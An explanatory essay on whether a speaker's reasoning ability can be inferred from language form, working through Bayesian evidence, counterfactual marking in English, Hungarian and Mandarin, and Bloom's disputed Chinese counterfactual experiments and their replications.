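# Can a speaker's reasoning abilities be inferred from the form of their language?

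## What does it take to infer an ability from the form of speech?

Speech is often the best evidence people have of how someone else reasons, and they draw conclusions from its form as well as its content. Form here means the grammatical and structural features of an utterance or text (its constructions, embedding, length and density), not whether its content is right. Suppose a gardener talks about her dead plants all through a dry summer but never says "if it had rained, the plants would have grown", and a listener concludes that she cannot think about what did not happen.

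Inferences of this kind date back to at least 1751, when the French philosopher Denis Diderot argued that French word order matches the natural order of ideas better than that of any other language. He concluded that French suits the sciences, while Greek, Latin, Italian and English suit literature. The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), cites this argument as an example of a naive view of language that has persisted into modern times. Like the listener judging the gardener, Diderot inferred the quality of thought from the form of sentences, though he was ranking whole languages rather than judging one speaker.

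### Four claims that sound like one

The listener's conclusion runs together several claims that need different evidence:

- The gardener's language has no construction for saying what would have happened.
- The language has one, but the gardener does not use it.
- The gardener does not, as a matter of habit, think about what might have happened instead.
- The gardener cannot think about it.

A grammar of a language can show whether a construction exists, and a recording can show whether a speaker used it, but neither tests her thinking. Learning her habits of thought would require observing what she considers on many occasions when nobody prompts her. The claim that she lacks an ability is much stronger, and would require evidence that she fails even when someone asks her directly and gives her time and a reason to try.

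The listener thinks the speaker lacks counterfactual reasoning, the ability to work out what would have followed if a known fact had been different, while holding the unaffected facts fixed. Here, she would imagine the same soil, seed and slugs with different rain, and work out what the garden bed would look like. She could do all of that and report the result as "It was the weather, not the seed."

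Number marking in Yucatec Maya, an indigenous language of southeastern Mexico, shows how much the claims can differ. English requires a plural on nouns for animals and for separate objects (dogs, chairs), but not for materials such as mud. In Yucatec the plural is always optional, though speakers often use it for animals. Lucy (2014), in *Methodological approaches in the study of linguistic relativity*, uses this contrast to make a prediction about attention and describes a test of it. Speakers of each language saw a line drawing of an everyday scene and several altered copies, each with a different number of some animal, object or material, and judged which copy was most like the original. English speakers always chose the copy with the altered material. Yucatec speakers split their choices about evenly between the altered object and the altered material, and rarely chose the altered animal.

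So the number of objects mattered less to the Yucatec speakers. But they did notice number, because they rejected the copies in which the number of animals had changed. The result fits a difference in what people habitually notice about different kinds of things, and doesn't support a claim of inability.

Benjamin Lee Whorf, the American linguist usually associated with the idea that language shapes thought, may have held only a weak version of it. *An action suit, not a straightjacket* reads him as allowing that people can understand other renderings of reality and can think without language, and as claiming only that their habits of wording lead them to overlook things. The stronger view, linguistic determinism, holds that a language fixes what its speakers can think. Wolff and Holmes (2010), in *Linguistic relativity*, reject determinism as untenable because it predicts that thought is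 tied closely to language and only loosely to the world. Inferring a missing ability from a missing construction requires something close to determinism, but the gardener's thinking can also draw on what she sees, including the bed of dead plants.

### What speakers do and what they can do

Linguists describe part of this gap with Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, free of memory limits, distraction, shifts of interest and slips. In one of Chomsky's examples, the rules of English generate the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" and give it a meaning in the ordinary way, but speakers avoid it because nesting one relative clause inside another overloads memory. Someone who found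 no such phrases in recordings and concluded that they were ungrammatical would mistake a memory limit for a gap in knowledge. Chomsky treats performance as evidence about competence, but he concedes that few reliable procedures exist for inferring competence from it.

His term "competence" covers only knowledge of a language, and the gardener's case needs a wider one. Here, "capacity" means what a speaker or system can do under suitable conditions. "Performance" means what the speaker or system does on a given occasion, which also depends on memory, motive, instructions and understanding of the task.

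Psychologists faced the same difficulty when they built tests. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) define a construct as an attribute that people are assumed to have and that test performance is assumed to reflect. A test has construct validity to the extent that evidence supports interpreting its scores as a measure of that attribute. In one of their examples, students whose palms sweat more when they are told they have failed a psychology exam score higher on a measure. The measure might reflect proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and more findings are needed to choose between them. Anxiety becomes the better interpretation if the scores also correlate with other people's ratings of tenseness and hardly at all with vocational aims.

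Cronbach and Meehl add that, strictly, one validates a principle for making inferences, not a test. The idea therefore also applies to ordinary conversation, where the listener is using the gardener's talk as a one-item test of reasoning. Even professionally designed tests often lack this kind of support. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers do the work Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

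### How much should the listener's opinion move?

Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the inference a formula:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(form | capacity) / P(form | no capacity)

The odds are the probability that the speaker has the capacity divided by the probability that she lacks it. The prior odds are the odds before the listener hears her, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. P(form | capacity) is the probability of hearing the form from a speaker who has the capacity. Statisticians call this a likelihood, which expresses "the degree to which the hypothesis predicts the data" (*Bayes' Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the form is if the speaker has the capacity than if she lacks it.

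Suppose that in an hour's talk about a failed garden, 60% of people who can reason counterfactually would use the "if it had rained" construction, and 5% of people who cannot would use it anyway, perhaps as a set phrase. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.05 = 12. A listener who starts from even odds and hears the construction should move to odds of 12 to 1 that the speaker can reason counterfactually, a probability of about 92%.

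The probability of not hearing the construction in the hour is 0.4 if the gardener can reason counterfactually and 0.95 if he or she can't. The ratio of these is 0.42, so not hearing it lowers a 50% probability that the gardener has the ability only to about 30%. This is much weaker evidence than hearing the construction, which nearly settles the question.

*Inductive Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Hearing the form supports the capacity mainly in this way, since only 5% of speakers who lack the capacity would use the form. Not hearing it is weaker evidence against the capacity, because 40% of capable speakers would not have used the form either. For the form's absence to count as heavily against the capacity as its presence counts for it, capable speakers would have to use the form in about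 92% of such conversations.

In a shorter sample, the absence of the construction is even weaker evidence. If 10% of capable speakers and 1% of the others would use it in a five-minute chat, hearing it still gives a likelihood ratio of 10, but not hearing it lowers a 50% probability that the speaker is capable only to 48%. Absence can be the stronger evidence when a phrase is very common. If 90% of capable speakers and 80% of the others would use it, hearing it raises a 50% probability only to 53%, while not hearing it lowers that probability to 33%.

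The formula also applies to the claim that the gardener's language has no such construction. If the claim is true, none of the language's speakers will produce one, whatever their reasoning abilities. The probability that she doesn't use it is then 1 whether or not she has the ability, so the ratio is 1 and the listener has learned nothing about it. The explanation that the language lacks the construction because its speakers lack the capacity would need separate evidence, since that is the point in dispute.

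Listening for longer helps less than it seems to. Treating ten silent hours as independent evidence and multiplying them together would lower even odds to about 1 in 5,700. But if the gardener's dialect explains the silence, the hours aren't independent, and multiplying them wrongly counts the same evidence ten times.

Even odds were also a strange starting point. A listener who believes that 99 adults in 100 can reason counterfactually starts at 99 to 1. With the same invented figures, a silent hour lowers the odds to about 42 to 1, which is still a 98% probability that the gardener has the ability. A listener who concludes that she cannot think about what did not happen has either started with a low estimate of her ability or treated silence as much stronger evidence than it is.

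In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Matthew Brewer calls the rule that missing evidence counts against a hypothesis when we would strongly expect to find some the Probabilistic View. He thinks the rule fails to describe the sciences of the deep past, where researchers argue from missing evidence even though they could seldom expect to find any. He proposes that such arguments are warranted because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions that connect a hypothesis with what anyone could observe. Brewer's case study comes from geology, but his proposal fits the gardener fairly well. Her silence is weak evidence about what she can think, though it is still a decent reason to find out how people talk where she grew up.

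### Conditions for a sound inference

None of the figures above came from a measurement, and a real listener seldom has any that did. The formula does show what the listener would have to establish. An inference from form to capacity is sound to the extent that:

1. the form is hard to produce without the capacity;
2. speakers who have the capacity would normally use the form on such an occasion;
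3. rival causes, such as dialect, schooling, motive and imitation, are under control;
4. an independent test of the capacity exists.

Inferring an ability from the presence of a form depends mainly on how hard the form is to produce without that ability, while inferring a lack of ability from the form's absence depends mainly on how regularly capable speakers use it. Either inference can fail when something other than the ability affects whether a speaker uses the form. The gardener may avoid talking about what might have been because it seems like self-pity. A schoolchild may have been drilled in conditional sentences for a term. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a parallel case in coaching for mental tests. If the coaching improves a pupil's intellectual work in school, a test whose scores rise with it remains valid, but if it improves only test-taking, the test has been measuring something else.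 The same question arises for any speaker who has picked up the form from others, including a computer system that learned from human text.

A difference in performance between two groups may also have causes other than language. Alfred Bloom claimed in 1981 that Chinese speakers were less capable of counterfactual reasoning than English speakers because Chinese lacks the English kind of marking. In *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Whorf?*, Casasanto (2008) objects to the design of Bloom's study, regardless of its results, because it predicted only that one group would do better. A group that does better on counterfactual problems might also do better on many other kinds of problem unrelated to any difference in grammar. A good prediction specifies where the groups should differ and where they should not. Lucy predicted that English and Yucatec speakers would differ over objects but agree over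 animals and materials, a pattern that is hard to explain by a general difference in ability or schooling.

Casual judgments of other people's speech almost never meet the demand for an independent test. Casasanto calls inferring cognitive differences from linguistic differences alone "hopelessly circular", because the difference in speech is then the only evidence for the difference in thought. Linguistic patterns can suggest a hypothesis, but testing it takes evidence from outside language. Lucy asks that such tests examine individual speakers, use familiar materials and call for a nonverbal response.

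Counterfactual reasoning is hard to test without relying on language. A researcher could show the gardener pictures of a flourishing bed and a dead one and ask her to point to the bed she would have had with rain. But the instruction itself needs grammar, and a natural way to word it uses the same construction whose absence raised doubts about her reasoning. Lucy recommends varying the instructions to check that their wording is not producing the result.

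Suppose the gardener passes, although the listener predicted that someone who never uses the construction would fail. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations for such a mismatch. The measure may not reflect the attribute, in which case whether she uses the construction is a poor guide to her reasoning. The theory behind the prediction may be wrong. Or the experiment may have been flawed, for instance if she chose the flourishing bed because it was the prettier picture. A single result cannot decide among these. If she chooses correctly again when the right answer is the dead bed, her preference for the prettier picture is ruled out as an explanation, and the results cast more doubt on the listener's theory than on her reasoning.

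## How do languages mark a counterfactual, and how much does a marker reveal?

When the gardener says "If the soil is wet, the seeds are growing", she leaves open whether the soil is wet. When she says "If the soil was wet, the seeds would be growing", most hearers conclude that it is dry. Both sentences are about today, but in the second, "is" has become "was" and the main clause has gained "would", which linguists analyze as "will" plus past tense. Words or constructions like these, which signal that a condition is contrary to fact, are called counterfactual markers.

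The past tense that marks a counterfactual does not refer to past time. Iatridou shows this in *Grammar matters* by adding adverbs. "She had a car right now" is ungrammatical because "had" clashes with "right now", but "If she had a car right now, she would be happy" is fine. Likewise, "He left tomorrow" is ungrammatical, but "If he left tomorrow, he would get there next week" is fine. Removing the extra layer of past tense, which Iatridou calls "fake past", shows what time the sentence is about. "If she had a car right now" becomes "if she has a car right now", which is about the present. "If it had rained" has two layers, so it becomes "if it rained", which is about the past.

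Iatridou (2000) explains this use of the past tense by giving the tense a more abstract meaning than "past", namely exclusion. Applied to times, it excludes the present moment, which leaves the past. Applied to possible worlds (complete ways that things might be), it excludes the actual one, and the hearer considers how things would be in the others. This does not by itself explain why "John slept" can only be about the past, never about a sleep that he may be having now. Iatridou replies that the reading about other worlds needs something in the sentence that gives access to them, but Karawani, Kauf and Zeijlstra object in *The Asymmetry of Past Tense* that she does not formalize this requirement.

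Other linguists think the past tense in these sentences does refer to past time. On their view, "if it had rained" refers to a moment in the summer when rain was still possible, and the rest of the sentence describes what would have followed. But people also say "If there had been no big bang, we wouldn't be here", and von Fintel and Iatridou (2023), in *Prolegomena to a theory of X-marking*, doubt that anyone who says this must believe there was an earlier time when the big bang might not have happened.

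### A marked condition can still be true

Philosophers tend to call these conditionals subjunctive, and linguists tend to call them counterfactual. Von Fintel and Iatridou reject both names. Dutch has such conditionals but no subjunctive mood. French has a subjunctive but doesn't use it in these conditionals, and Icelandic speakers use one in some conditionals that leave the matter open. "Counterfactual" is also misleading, since a clerk who says "If you took the 5 pm train, you would get there by midnight" is not suggesting that the customer will miss it. Von Fintel and Iatridou propose the term "X-marking", with X for "extra", for whatever distinguishes these conditionals from ordinary or open ones, which they call "O-marked".

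The best-known argument against the term "counterfactual" was published by the logician Alan Ross Anderson in 1951. A doctor examining a patient says, "If Jones had swallowed arsenic, his symptoms would have been exactly the ones he has now." Her sentence has the full English marking, but she may well believe that Jones took arsenic, and may even be offering the symptoms as evidence for it. A detective can use the same grammar to argue that something did not happen. If the suspect had come in from the garden, there would have been muddy footprints, and there are none, so he didn't. If the marking already meant that the suspect hadn't come in from the garden, the detective's conclusion would be redundant.

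Von Fintel and Iatridou use an idea from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to explain what X-marking means. An ordinary conditional is limited to possibilities that fit what people already know or take for granted. X-marking signals that the speaker is also considering possibilities outside that range. The doctor, for instance, sets aside the symptoms everyone can see and asks what symptoms one would expect from arsenic.

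A conditional with X-marking can cover possibilities outside the known facts without excluding the actual world. Iatridou's 2000 account held that X-marking always excludes the actual world. If that were right, a detective who had just announced that the butler did it with an ice-pick could sensibly add, "If the butler had done it, he would have used a dagger." The addition is incoherent, and von Fintel and Iatridou now consider the exclusion account incorrect. *Modal interpretation of tense in subjunctive conditionals* (Mackay 2019) offers a successor that still ties the past tense to possible worlds but allows the actual world to be among them.

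Hearers usually conclude that the condition is false. Most linguists treat this as an implicature, something a hearer infers from the speaker's choice of words even though the words don't strictly mean it. In one prominent version of this view, the hearer notices that the gardener could have used the ordinary form, which would have treated rain as a real possibility, and infers that she avoided it for a reason.

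Hungarian comes closer to having a pure counterfactual marker. Its speakers add a suffix, *-na* or *-ne*, to the verbs of an ordinary conditional, and the suffix appears to have no other use. But they also add it in "If he left tomorrow, he would get there next week", when he might still leave. So even a suffix used only for X-marking doesn't guarantee that the condition is false.

### Mandarin without a past tense

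Mandarin has no obligatory tense endings, so its speakers cannot add a layer of past tense to the verb. Bloom thought the language had no distinct device for signaling a counterfactual. *Ways of expressing counterfactual conditionals in Mandarin Chinese* (Jiang 2019) describes four strategies: fixed expressions, aspect markers, time adverbs and inference from the condition itself. In Jiang's examples, LE stands for the particle or suffix *le*.

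| Strategy | Mandarin | Word for word | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expression *yaobushi* | *yaobushi ta daogui, zhe-jian shi zao jiu ban wan le* | if-not-be he play-tricks, this matter early then deal finish LE | If he hadn't been playing tricks, this would be settled by now. |
| Fixed expression *zaozhidao* | *zaozhidao hui milu, laozi jiu bu lai zhe huangshanyeling le* | early-know will lose-way, I then not come this wild-place LE | If I'd known I would get lost, I wouldn't have come out here. |
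| Aspect marker *le* | *ruguo you-le dian, deng jiu hui liang le* | if have-LE electricity, light then will be-on LE | If there were electricity, the light would be on. |
| Adverb *zao* | *yaoshi zao fajin nage renyiqiu, bisai jiu jieshu le* | if early shoot-in that free-kick, match then end LE | If that free kick had gone in in time, the match would be over. |
| Absurd condition | *ruguo taiyang cong xibian chulai, wo yiding jia gei ni* | if sun from west come-out, I certainly marry to you | If the sun rose in the west, I'd certainly marry you. |

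*Yaobushi* is the closest Mandarin comes to a dedicated counterfactual marker. Wang (2012), in *The Ingredients of Counterfactuality in Mandarin Chinese*, finds that it always produces a counterfactual reading, while Jiang allows a few cases where it just means "if that is not the case".

*Yaobushi* is also limited in use. It has to be followed by a true statement, which it then negates, and Jiang notes that the pattern becomes especially awkward when that statement is itself negative. "If it had rained" rests on a negative fact, that it did not rain, so a Mandarin-speaking gardener would have trouble fitting her thought into *yaobushi* word for word and would do better with something like "if it hadn't been for the drought". *Zaozhidao* has a different limit, because the if-clause has to take the speaker's own point of view. It suits "if I'd known how dry it would be" but not a remark about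 what the rain might have done. Jiang is surprised that Bloom mentions neither expression.

The aspect markers work more like English. The suffix *le* presents an event as completed, and a related suffix, *guo*, presents it as something a person has experienced. A speaker who attaches *le* to a condition about the present describes a supposed state as if it were already established. Jiang argues that this mismatch prompts the hearer to consider a situation other than the actual one, much as "had" does beside "right now". The effect is subtle, and the opposite mismatch can also produce it, as when a speaker leaves out *le* in talking about the past, where speakers often use it.

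*Zao* normally picks out a time before the one under discussion. It can't do that in the free-kick example, because the ball never went in, so Jiang takes it to point to an event in another possible world. In a main clause it behaves more like "would", as in the sentence about the man playing tricks. According to Wang, speakers using many of these forms build an unreal condition partly out of words that normally report things that have happened.

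Sometimes a counterfactual needs no marker. The marriage proposal is clear without one because everyone knows where the sun rises. English speakers also leave out the marker in "If you are the king, then I am the queen", an example from Jiang's *Chinese and Counterfactual Reasoning*. The condition doesn't have to be absurd. Before a free kick, a Mandarin speaker can use a sentence meaning "if this free kick goes in, the match will go to extra time". After a miss, the same words mean "if it had gone in, the match would have gone to extra time". According to Jiang, speakers can leave out any of the markers if the context makes the meaning clear, and they use more explicit ones when it doesn't.

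### What does a marker predict?

Whether Mandarin has counterfactual markers depends a good deal on what counts as one. Jiang (2000) rejected all the candidates because each could appear in a sentence that was not counterfactual. Feng and Yi (2006), in *What If Chinese Had Linguistic Markers for Counterfactual Conditionals?*, reply that English would fail the same test, and Anderson's example of the patient supports this. Feng and Yi instead define a marker statistically, as a form whose presence makes a counterfactual reading much more probable than its absence does.

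To look for such forms, they had a native speaker collect 200 sentences for each candidate from a Peking University text database or through internet search engines. Two other native speakers then judged whether each sentence was counterfactual or open. They agreed on 86% of the sentences, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73. Averaged over the two raters, the share of counterfactual sentences was 91% for *yaobushi*, 83% for *zao*, 21% for *le* and 9% for *dehua*, an ending for if-clauses. The share was 92% for a phrase meaning "should have been", which doesn't need an "if", so the gardener can express regret about the summer by saying that it should have rained.

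The raters judged 43% of the sentences with *yaoburan* ("if not so" or "otherwise") to be counterfactual, which conflicts with Jiang's view that the word never introduces a counterfactual. An English parallel suggests how both might be partly right. "I took an umbrella; otherwise I would have got wet" contains no false if-clause, but it is plainly about something that did not happen.

Readers of corpus sentences can also use clues other than the marker, such as facts they already know. Feng and Yi therefore ran a rating study with 48 sentence frames in which the condition had no logical connection with the outcome, so that readers could not use the content to judge whether a sentence was counterfactual. Thirty students at Duke University read the sentences in English and 30 at Peking University read them in Chinese, and both groups rated how likely related statements were to be true. Adding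 *le*, *zao* or *yaobushi* made the Chinese readers significantly more likely to take a sentence as counterfactual. English readers responded strongly to past forms such as "had played" but were less sure about "If Michael did not play basketball, he would play tennis", perhaps because "did not play" also looks like a simple past.

The Chinese students also chose which of two sentences, one open and one counterfactual, fitted a gap in a dialogue. Feng and Yi measured the link between the dialogue and the choice with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two yes-or-no features are unrelated and 1 when they always go together. It was 0.89 for *le*, 0.74 for *zao* and 0.53 for *yaobushi*. *Le* had seemed a weak marker in the corpus, but it had the highest coefficient when readers could compare two sentences directly. This may be partly because the sentence competing with the *le* sentence seems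 to have ended in another particle, *ba*, while the competing sentences for the other two markers did not.

The results of the reading-time study are much less clear. New groups of 30 students in each country read the same sentences one word at a time. English readers spent longer per word on past counterfactuals than on present-tense open conditionals, but these sentences differ in tense as well as in counterfactual meaning. Chinese readers showed no overall difference and slowed down only at the end of sentences with *zao*. The experiment did not detect readers switching to a different way of reading as soon as they saw a marker.

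### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

Feng and Yi did not know what share of Chinese sentences is counterfactual by their own definition, and they acknowledge that this makes their lower percentages hard to interpret. If 5% of conditionals are counterfactual, the 21% for *le* means that seeing *le* multiplies the odds of a counterfactual reading by about 5. If the true share is 30%, the same 21% means that *le* makes a counterfactual reading less likely. *Yaobushi* makes a counterfactual reading much more likely in both cases, multiplying the odds by about 190 in the first and 24 in the second.

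The percentages also estimate only P(counterfactual | marker), the probability that a sentence containing the marker is counterfactual. An earlier researcher, Wu, asked native speakers to pick out counterfactual sentences in newspapers, then looked for recurring forms. That method estimates P(marker | counterfactual), the probability that a counterfactual sentence contains the marker, which can be very different.

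Imagine a collection of 10,000 conditionals, of which 1,000 are counterfactual. *Yaobushi* occurs in 100 of them and *le* in 3,000. If Feng and Yi's percentages hold, 91 of the *yaobushi* sentences and 630 of the *le* sentences are counterfactual. These counts are invented, but they show how far apart the two probabilities can be:

| Form | P(counterfactual \| marker) | P(marker \| counterfactual) |
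|---|---|---|
| *yaobushi* | 91% | 9.1% |
| *le* | 21% | 63% |

A reader can be fairly confident that a sentence containing *yaobushi* is counterfactual, but searching for the word will miss 909 of the 1,000 counterfactuals.

A more recent conference paper by the linguist Yong Qian, *Unveiling Counterfactuality in Mandarin* (2025), measures how closely various forms go with counterfactual meaning in a Mandarin corpus and an English one. The slides for the talk, *Unveiling Counterfactuality in Mandarin Chinese* (2025), list the corpora at 1.29 million and 1 million words respectively. Yong finds that English has a "main trigger" system, in which a few grammatical forms such as "would" are the main signals of counterfactual meaning. In Mandarin, the meaning comes from several weaker cues together, including references to time, modal adverbs and certain kinds of negation, which Yong calls a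 "gestalt" system. The most common words in counterfactual sentences also have more even frequencies in Mandarin, whereas in English frequency drops sharply after the first few words.

This fits Jiang's description of speakers who add cues as they need them. However, Yong again uses the phi coefficient, which does not distinguish the two probabilities. In the invented collection above, phi is about 0.27 for *yaobushi* and 0.24 for *le*, although *yaobushi* is rare and almost decisive while *le* is common and weak. A strong marker that people seldom use can therefore show only a modest correlation. Yong describes Mandarin in 2025 as a language without overt counterfactual markers, but Yong's earlier *Typological Stage of Counterfactuals in Chinese* singled out *yaobushi* as the one dedicated marker on Wu's list.

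### From a grammar to its speakers

All these figures describe sentences, and neither corpus study gives a likelihood ratio for a speaker, because neither compared people who can reason counterfactually with people who cannot. But the invented collection gives some idea of how little the absence of a marker would reveal about a speaker. Suppose a Mandarin speaker utters ten counterfactual conditionals in an hour, each with an independent 9.1% chance of containing *yaobushi*. The chance that she never says *yaobushi* is about 39%, and in that case a listener who relied on that word would miss all ten counterfactuals.

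A grammar would not help the listener much either. Mandarin has no verb ending that corresponds to English X-marking, but its speakers can still express a counterfactual with a fixed phrase, a suffix, an adverb, or an equivalent of "should have". They can also use an ordinary conditional when the context shows that the condition is false, for example when everyone has just seen a player miss a goal.

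A language's counterfactual markers also change over time. Classical Chinese had a word, *wei*, for "if not". Jiang reports that most of the dedicated counterfactual markers scholars have identified in classical Chinese have fallen out of use. French speakers once used a past subjunctive in counterfactual conditionals and switched to the past indicative when the language lost that form. It would be strange if either population had lost some of its ability to think about what might have been, or if Hungarians had more of that ability because their language has a special suffix.

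A scattered or optional set of markers could still make counterfactual reasoning slower or more effortful, which is closer to what Bloom actually claimed.

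## Do speakers without a counterfactual construction reason less well about what might have been?

Alfred Bloom, the psychologist who made Chinese the test case for this question, gave a more guarded answer than many people remember. In *The Linguistic Shaping of Thought* (1981), he described a language with no word, grammatical form or intonation to signal that the events being discussed did not happen, and he offered Chinese as a real example. He reasoned that such a language would not prompt its speakers to build a schema, a ready-made mental pattern, for counterfactual thought. They could still think about what might have been, but in a passage that Feng and Yi quote from the book, he predicted that they would typically do so "less directly" than English speakers, with more mental effort, and would find it less natural.

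Bloom claims that a counterfactual marker leads speakers to form the schema, which saves them effort. Nobody can observe a schema, so the evidence has to come from the effects of the extra effort needed without one. People who find this reasoning laborious should still manage it on simple material, but make more mistakes when a text is long or abstract, like the one Bloom wrote.

### The Bier story

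Bier is an invented German philosopher of the eighteenth century. European philosophers of his time study natural phenomena one by one, while Chinese philosophers study how the phenomena are related. Chinese books have reached Europe, but nobody has translated them, and Bier cannot read Chinese. If he had been able to read it, he would have:

1. discovered that Chinese philosophers looked at relationships between phenomena;
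2. come under the influence of those philosophers;
3. created a new theory that covered both individual phenomena and their relationships;
4. influenced Western philosophy with the theory.

American and Chinese participants read the story in their own languages, then decided which, if any, of several restatements of these outcomes were true and explained their choice. Bloom counted an answer as correct only if the reader rejected all the outcomes because Bier knew no Chinese. On one version of the story, 97% of American university students gave that answer, compared with 63% of Chinese students (Bassetti, 2022, *Language and counterfactual reasoning in Chinese, English and ChineseL1-EnglishL2 reasoners*).

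The Chinese students didn't have the verb forms that guided the Americans, yet 63% of them gave the answer Bloom wanted. That is enough to rule out any general inability to reason about what might have been. The remaining gap between the two groups could reflect greater mental effort, as Bloom thought, or differences in the students, the translation or the scoring.

Bloom tested Chinese adults who were not students. In Chinese, 46% of them answered correctly. When he later tested a subgroup in English, 86% did. He concluded that the difficulty lay in the language, and that the readers were able and willing to reason counterfactually.

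Accounts of this result differ. Patricia Cheng, who published a critique of Bloom's book in 1985, gives the scores as 6% in Chinese and 86% in English. Both accounts could be right, because the 46% covers all the non-student adults, and the 6% might be the Chinese score of only those who went on to take the English test. Judging the effect of language requires the same people's scores in both languages, and a rise from 6% to 86% would be twice as large as a rise from 46%. Either way, the English test came later, so some of the improvement may have come from already knowing the story.

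### Is Bloom's answer the correct one?

Bloom's scoring depends on a logically invalid inference. Suppose Bier could not read Chinese, but would have influenced Western philosophy if he had read it. It would not follow that he did or didn't influence Western philosophy. In Bassetti's example, a missionary might have explained Chinese philosophy to him, but Bloom marked answers of this sort as wrong. The statement by Anderson's doctor also depends on that inference being invalid, since the symptoms in her main clause are real whether or not Jones swallowed arsenic.

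In strict logic, then, the best answer to Bloom's questions was that the text does not settle them. English speakers tend to infer more, because counterfactual wording suggests that the events described did not happen. In an experiment that Fillenbaum published in 1974, Americans heard counterfactual sentences, including one about a man who would have been on time if he had caught his plane. Almost half later recalled, wrongly, having heard that he did not arrive on time. Making the same kind of inference would have given them a high score on the Bier story.

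Bloom's preferred answer is still a sensible reading of the story. An author who wanted readers to consider a missionary would normally have mentioned one, and most people will conclude that Bier achieved none of these things. But they reach that conclusion partly by guessing what the author meant. A reader who doesn't guess hasn't failed at counterfactual reasoning, and a reader who thinks of the missionary has arguably done more of it than the test required.

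The outcomes also differ in how easily they could have come about some other way. Suppose, as an invented example, that there was a 2% chance that somebody told Bier about Chinese philosophy and, independently, a 10% chance that he noticed the relationships between phenomena by himself. The chance that Chinese philosophers influenced him is then at most 2%, but the chance that he drew other Europeans' attention to those relationships could be almost 12%. A reader who reasoned this way would reject the early outcomes more firmly than the last one, and Bloom's scoring would not distinguish that reader from someone who had lost track of the story.

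### Rewriting the story

Several critics thought the Chinese version of the story was at fault. Cheng objected that it left out *hui*, an auxiliary that can serve some of the functions of "would". If so, Bloom's readers lacked a cue that Chinese could have given them, and a poor score would reflect his translation. She also objected that his comparison confounded language with schooling. The results from bilingual adults partly address that second objection, since each adult had the same schooling when reading both versions. They don't address the objection about *hui*, because the English version used "would" throughout.

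Au (1983), in *Chinese and English counterfactuals*, repeated Bloom's inquiry in a series of studies and found no evidence that language affected how people interpreted the test story. In 1985, Liu criticized the story's wording and content, and also found that Chinese and English speakers performed similarly. Jiang summarizes Au as claiming that Chinese speakers understand counterfactuals better when the test questions are better.

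Bloom replied to the earlier of these studies in 1984. He argued that the participants knew English and could have learned from it the schema that their own language did not provide. He also objected to the use of simpler versions of the story. Bassetti agrees that none of the attempts to replicate Bloom's result used the same story with similar participants.

His complaint about simpler stories is reasonable. He had claimed that Chinese readers would struggle with abstract or complex material, so their success with something easier doesn't contradict him. But a clearer translation doesn't necessarily make the story easier. If rewording the Chinese removes the errors while the plot stays just as long and abstract, the original wording was a large part of the cause.

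The argument about English is harder to reconcile with Bloom's own results. His bilingual adults knew English well enough that 86% of them succeeded when tested in English. If knowing English had given them a general schema for counterfactuals, it should also have helped them in Chinese, but by Cheng's figure almost all of them failed in Chinese. The schema may work only when the text is in English, but then knowing English cannot explain why Au's participants did well in Chinese. Bloom could still say that Au's participants knew English better than his did. The problem is also smaller if the bilinguals' own score in Chinese was closer to 46%.

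Feng and Yi explain the failed replications differently. They found that some Chinese forms reliably signal a counterfactual, so they see no reason to expect a substantial difference between the two groups. They attribute the gap Bloom found mostly to translation and other technical problems.

If they are right, the experiments cannot show whether speakers without a counterfactual construction reason less well, because Chinese has such a construction. Equal scores would show that two different systems of marking both work. Jiang points out that some of Bloom's critics accept that Chinese has no markers and argue that its speakers reason counterfactually anyway. Their results would be direct evidence on the question only if Chinese does lack these markers.

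### Readers who reject the premise

A reader can also do badly on the test by refusing to go along with the story. Lardiere (1992), in *On the linguistic shaping of thought*, studied people from several Arabic-speaking countries. Arabic has a counterfactual marker, so Bloom's theory does not predict that its speakers would have difficulty. But the participants refused to engage with counterfactual tasks, which Lardiere attributed to culture. She concluded that the presence or absence of a construction cannot explain clear differences in how groups respond.

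The Arabic evidence shows that having a marker isn't enough to produce the American pattern of answers, and that low scores can have causes unrelated to grammar. It doesn't rule out that speakers who lack a marker and are willing to take part have a separate difficulty. A researcher looking for one would first have to identify the people who rejected the premise.

Bassetti gave 188 Chinese and English speakers a revised version of the Bier story in their native languages. One question was whether anyone had translated Chinese works into European languages by the eighteenth century. In the story, nobody had. Among older participants, 37% of the Chinese speakers failed to accept this, compared with 13% of the English speakers. Among younger participants, the figure was 23% for both languages combined.

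The participants who "failed to accept" the premise include anyone who answered that translations probably did not exist. Some participants may also have known that translations did exist, since Jesuits published Latin translations of Confucian texts in Paris in 1687. Participants were told to answer from the text, so using outside knowledge departed from the task, but it doesn't suggest any difficulty with reasoning.

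Doubts about the premise also affected the later answers. Of the 22 older Chinese participants who did not accept it, about half then rated the outcomes as true, probable or undecidable. These ratings make sense if someone thinks Bier might have read a translation. Bloom would have counted such people as wrong, and his percentages may include some of them.

### Chinese speakers who had not learned English at school

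Bassetti left these doubters out of the main analysis, which reduced the sample to 140. To address Bloom's objection about English, the study included 38 older Chinese speakers, born between 1939 and 1965, who went to school before English became a school subject in China. About half of them either had never studied English or described themselves as very unproficient. The other participants were 27 English speakers of similar age, 41 young Chinese speakers and 34 young English speakers.

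Participants judged two of the four outcomes, namely whether Chinese philosophers influenced Bier and whether he led European philosophers to notice the relationships among natural phenomena. They could call each one true, probable, undecidable, improbable or false, and there was no designated correct answer. If English verb forms make everything in the chain sound equally unreal, English speakers should reject both outcomes. Chinese speakers might be less certain about the more remote one.

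"False" was the most common answer in every group, at 73% for English speakers and 64% for Chinese speakers, and there was no reliable overall effect of language. Chinese speakers answered "undecidable" more often than English speakers (14% against 3%). Bloom's scoring would have lowered their scores for this answer, although it is the logically justified one.

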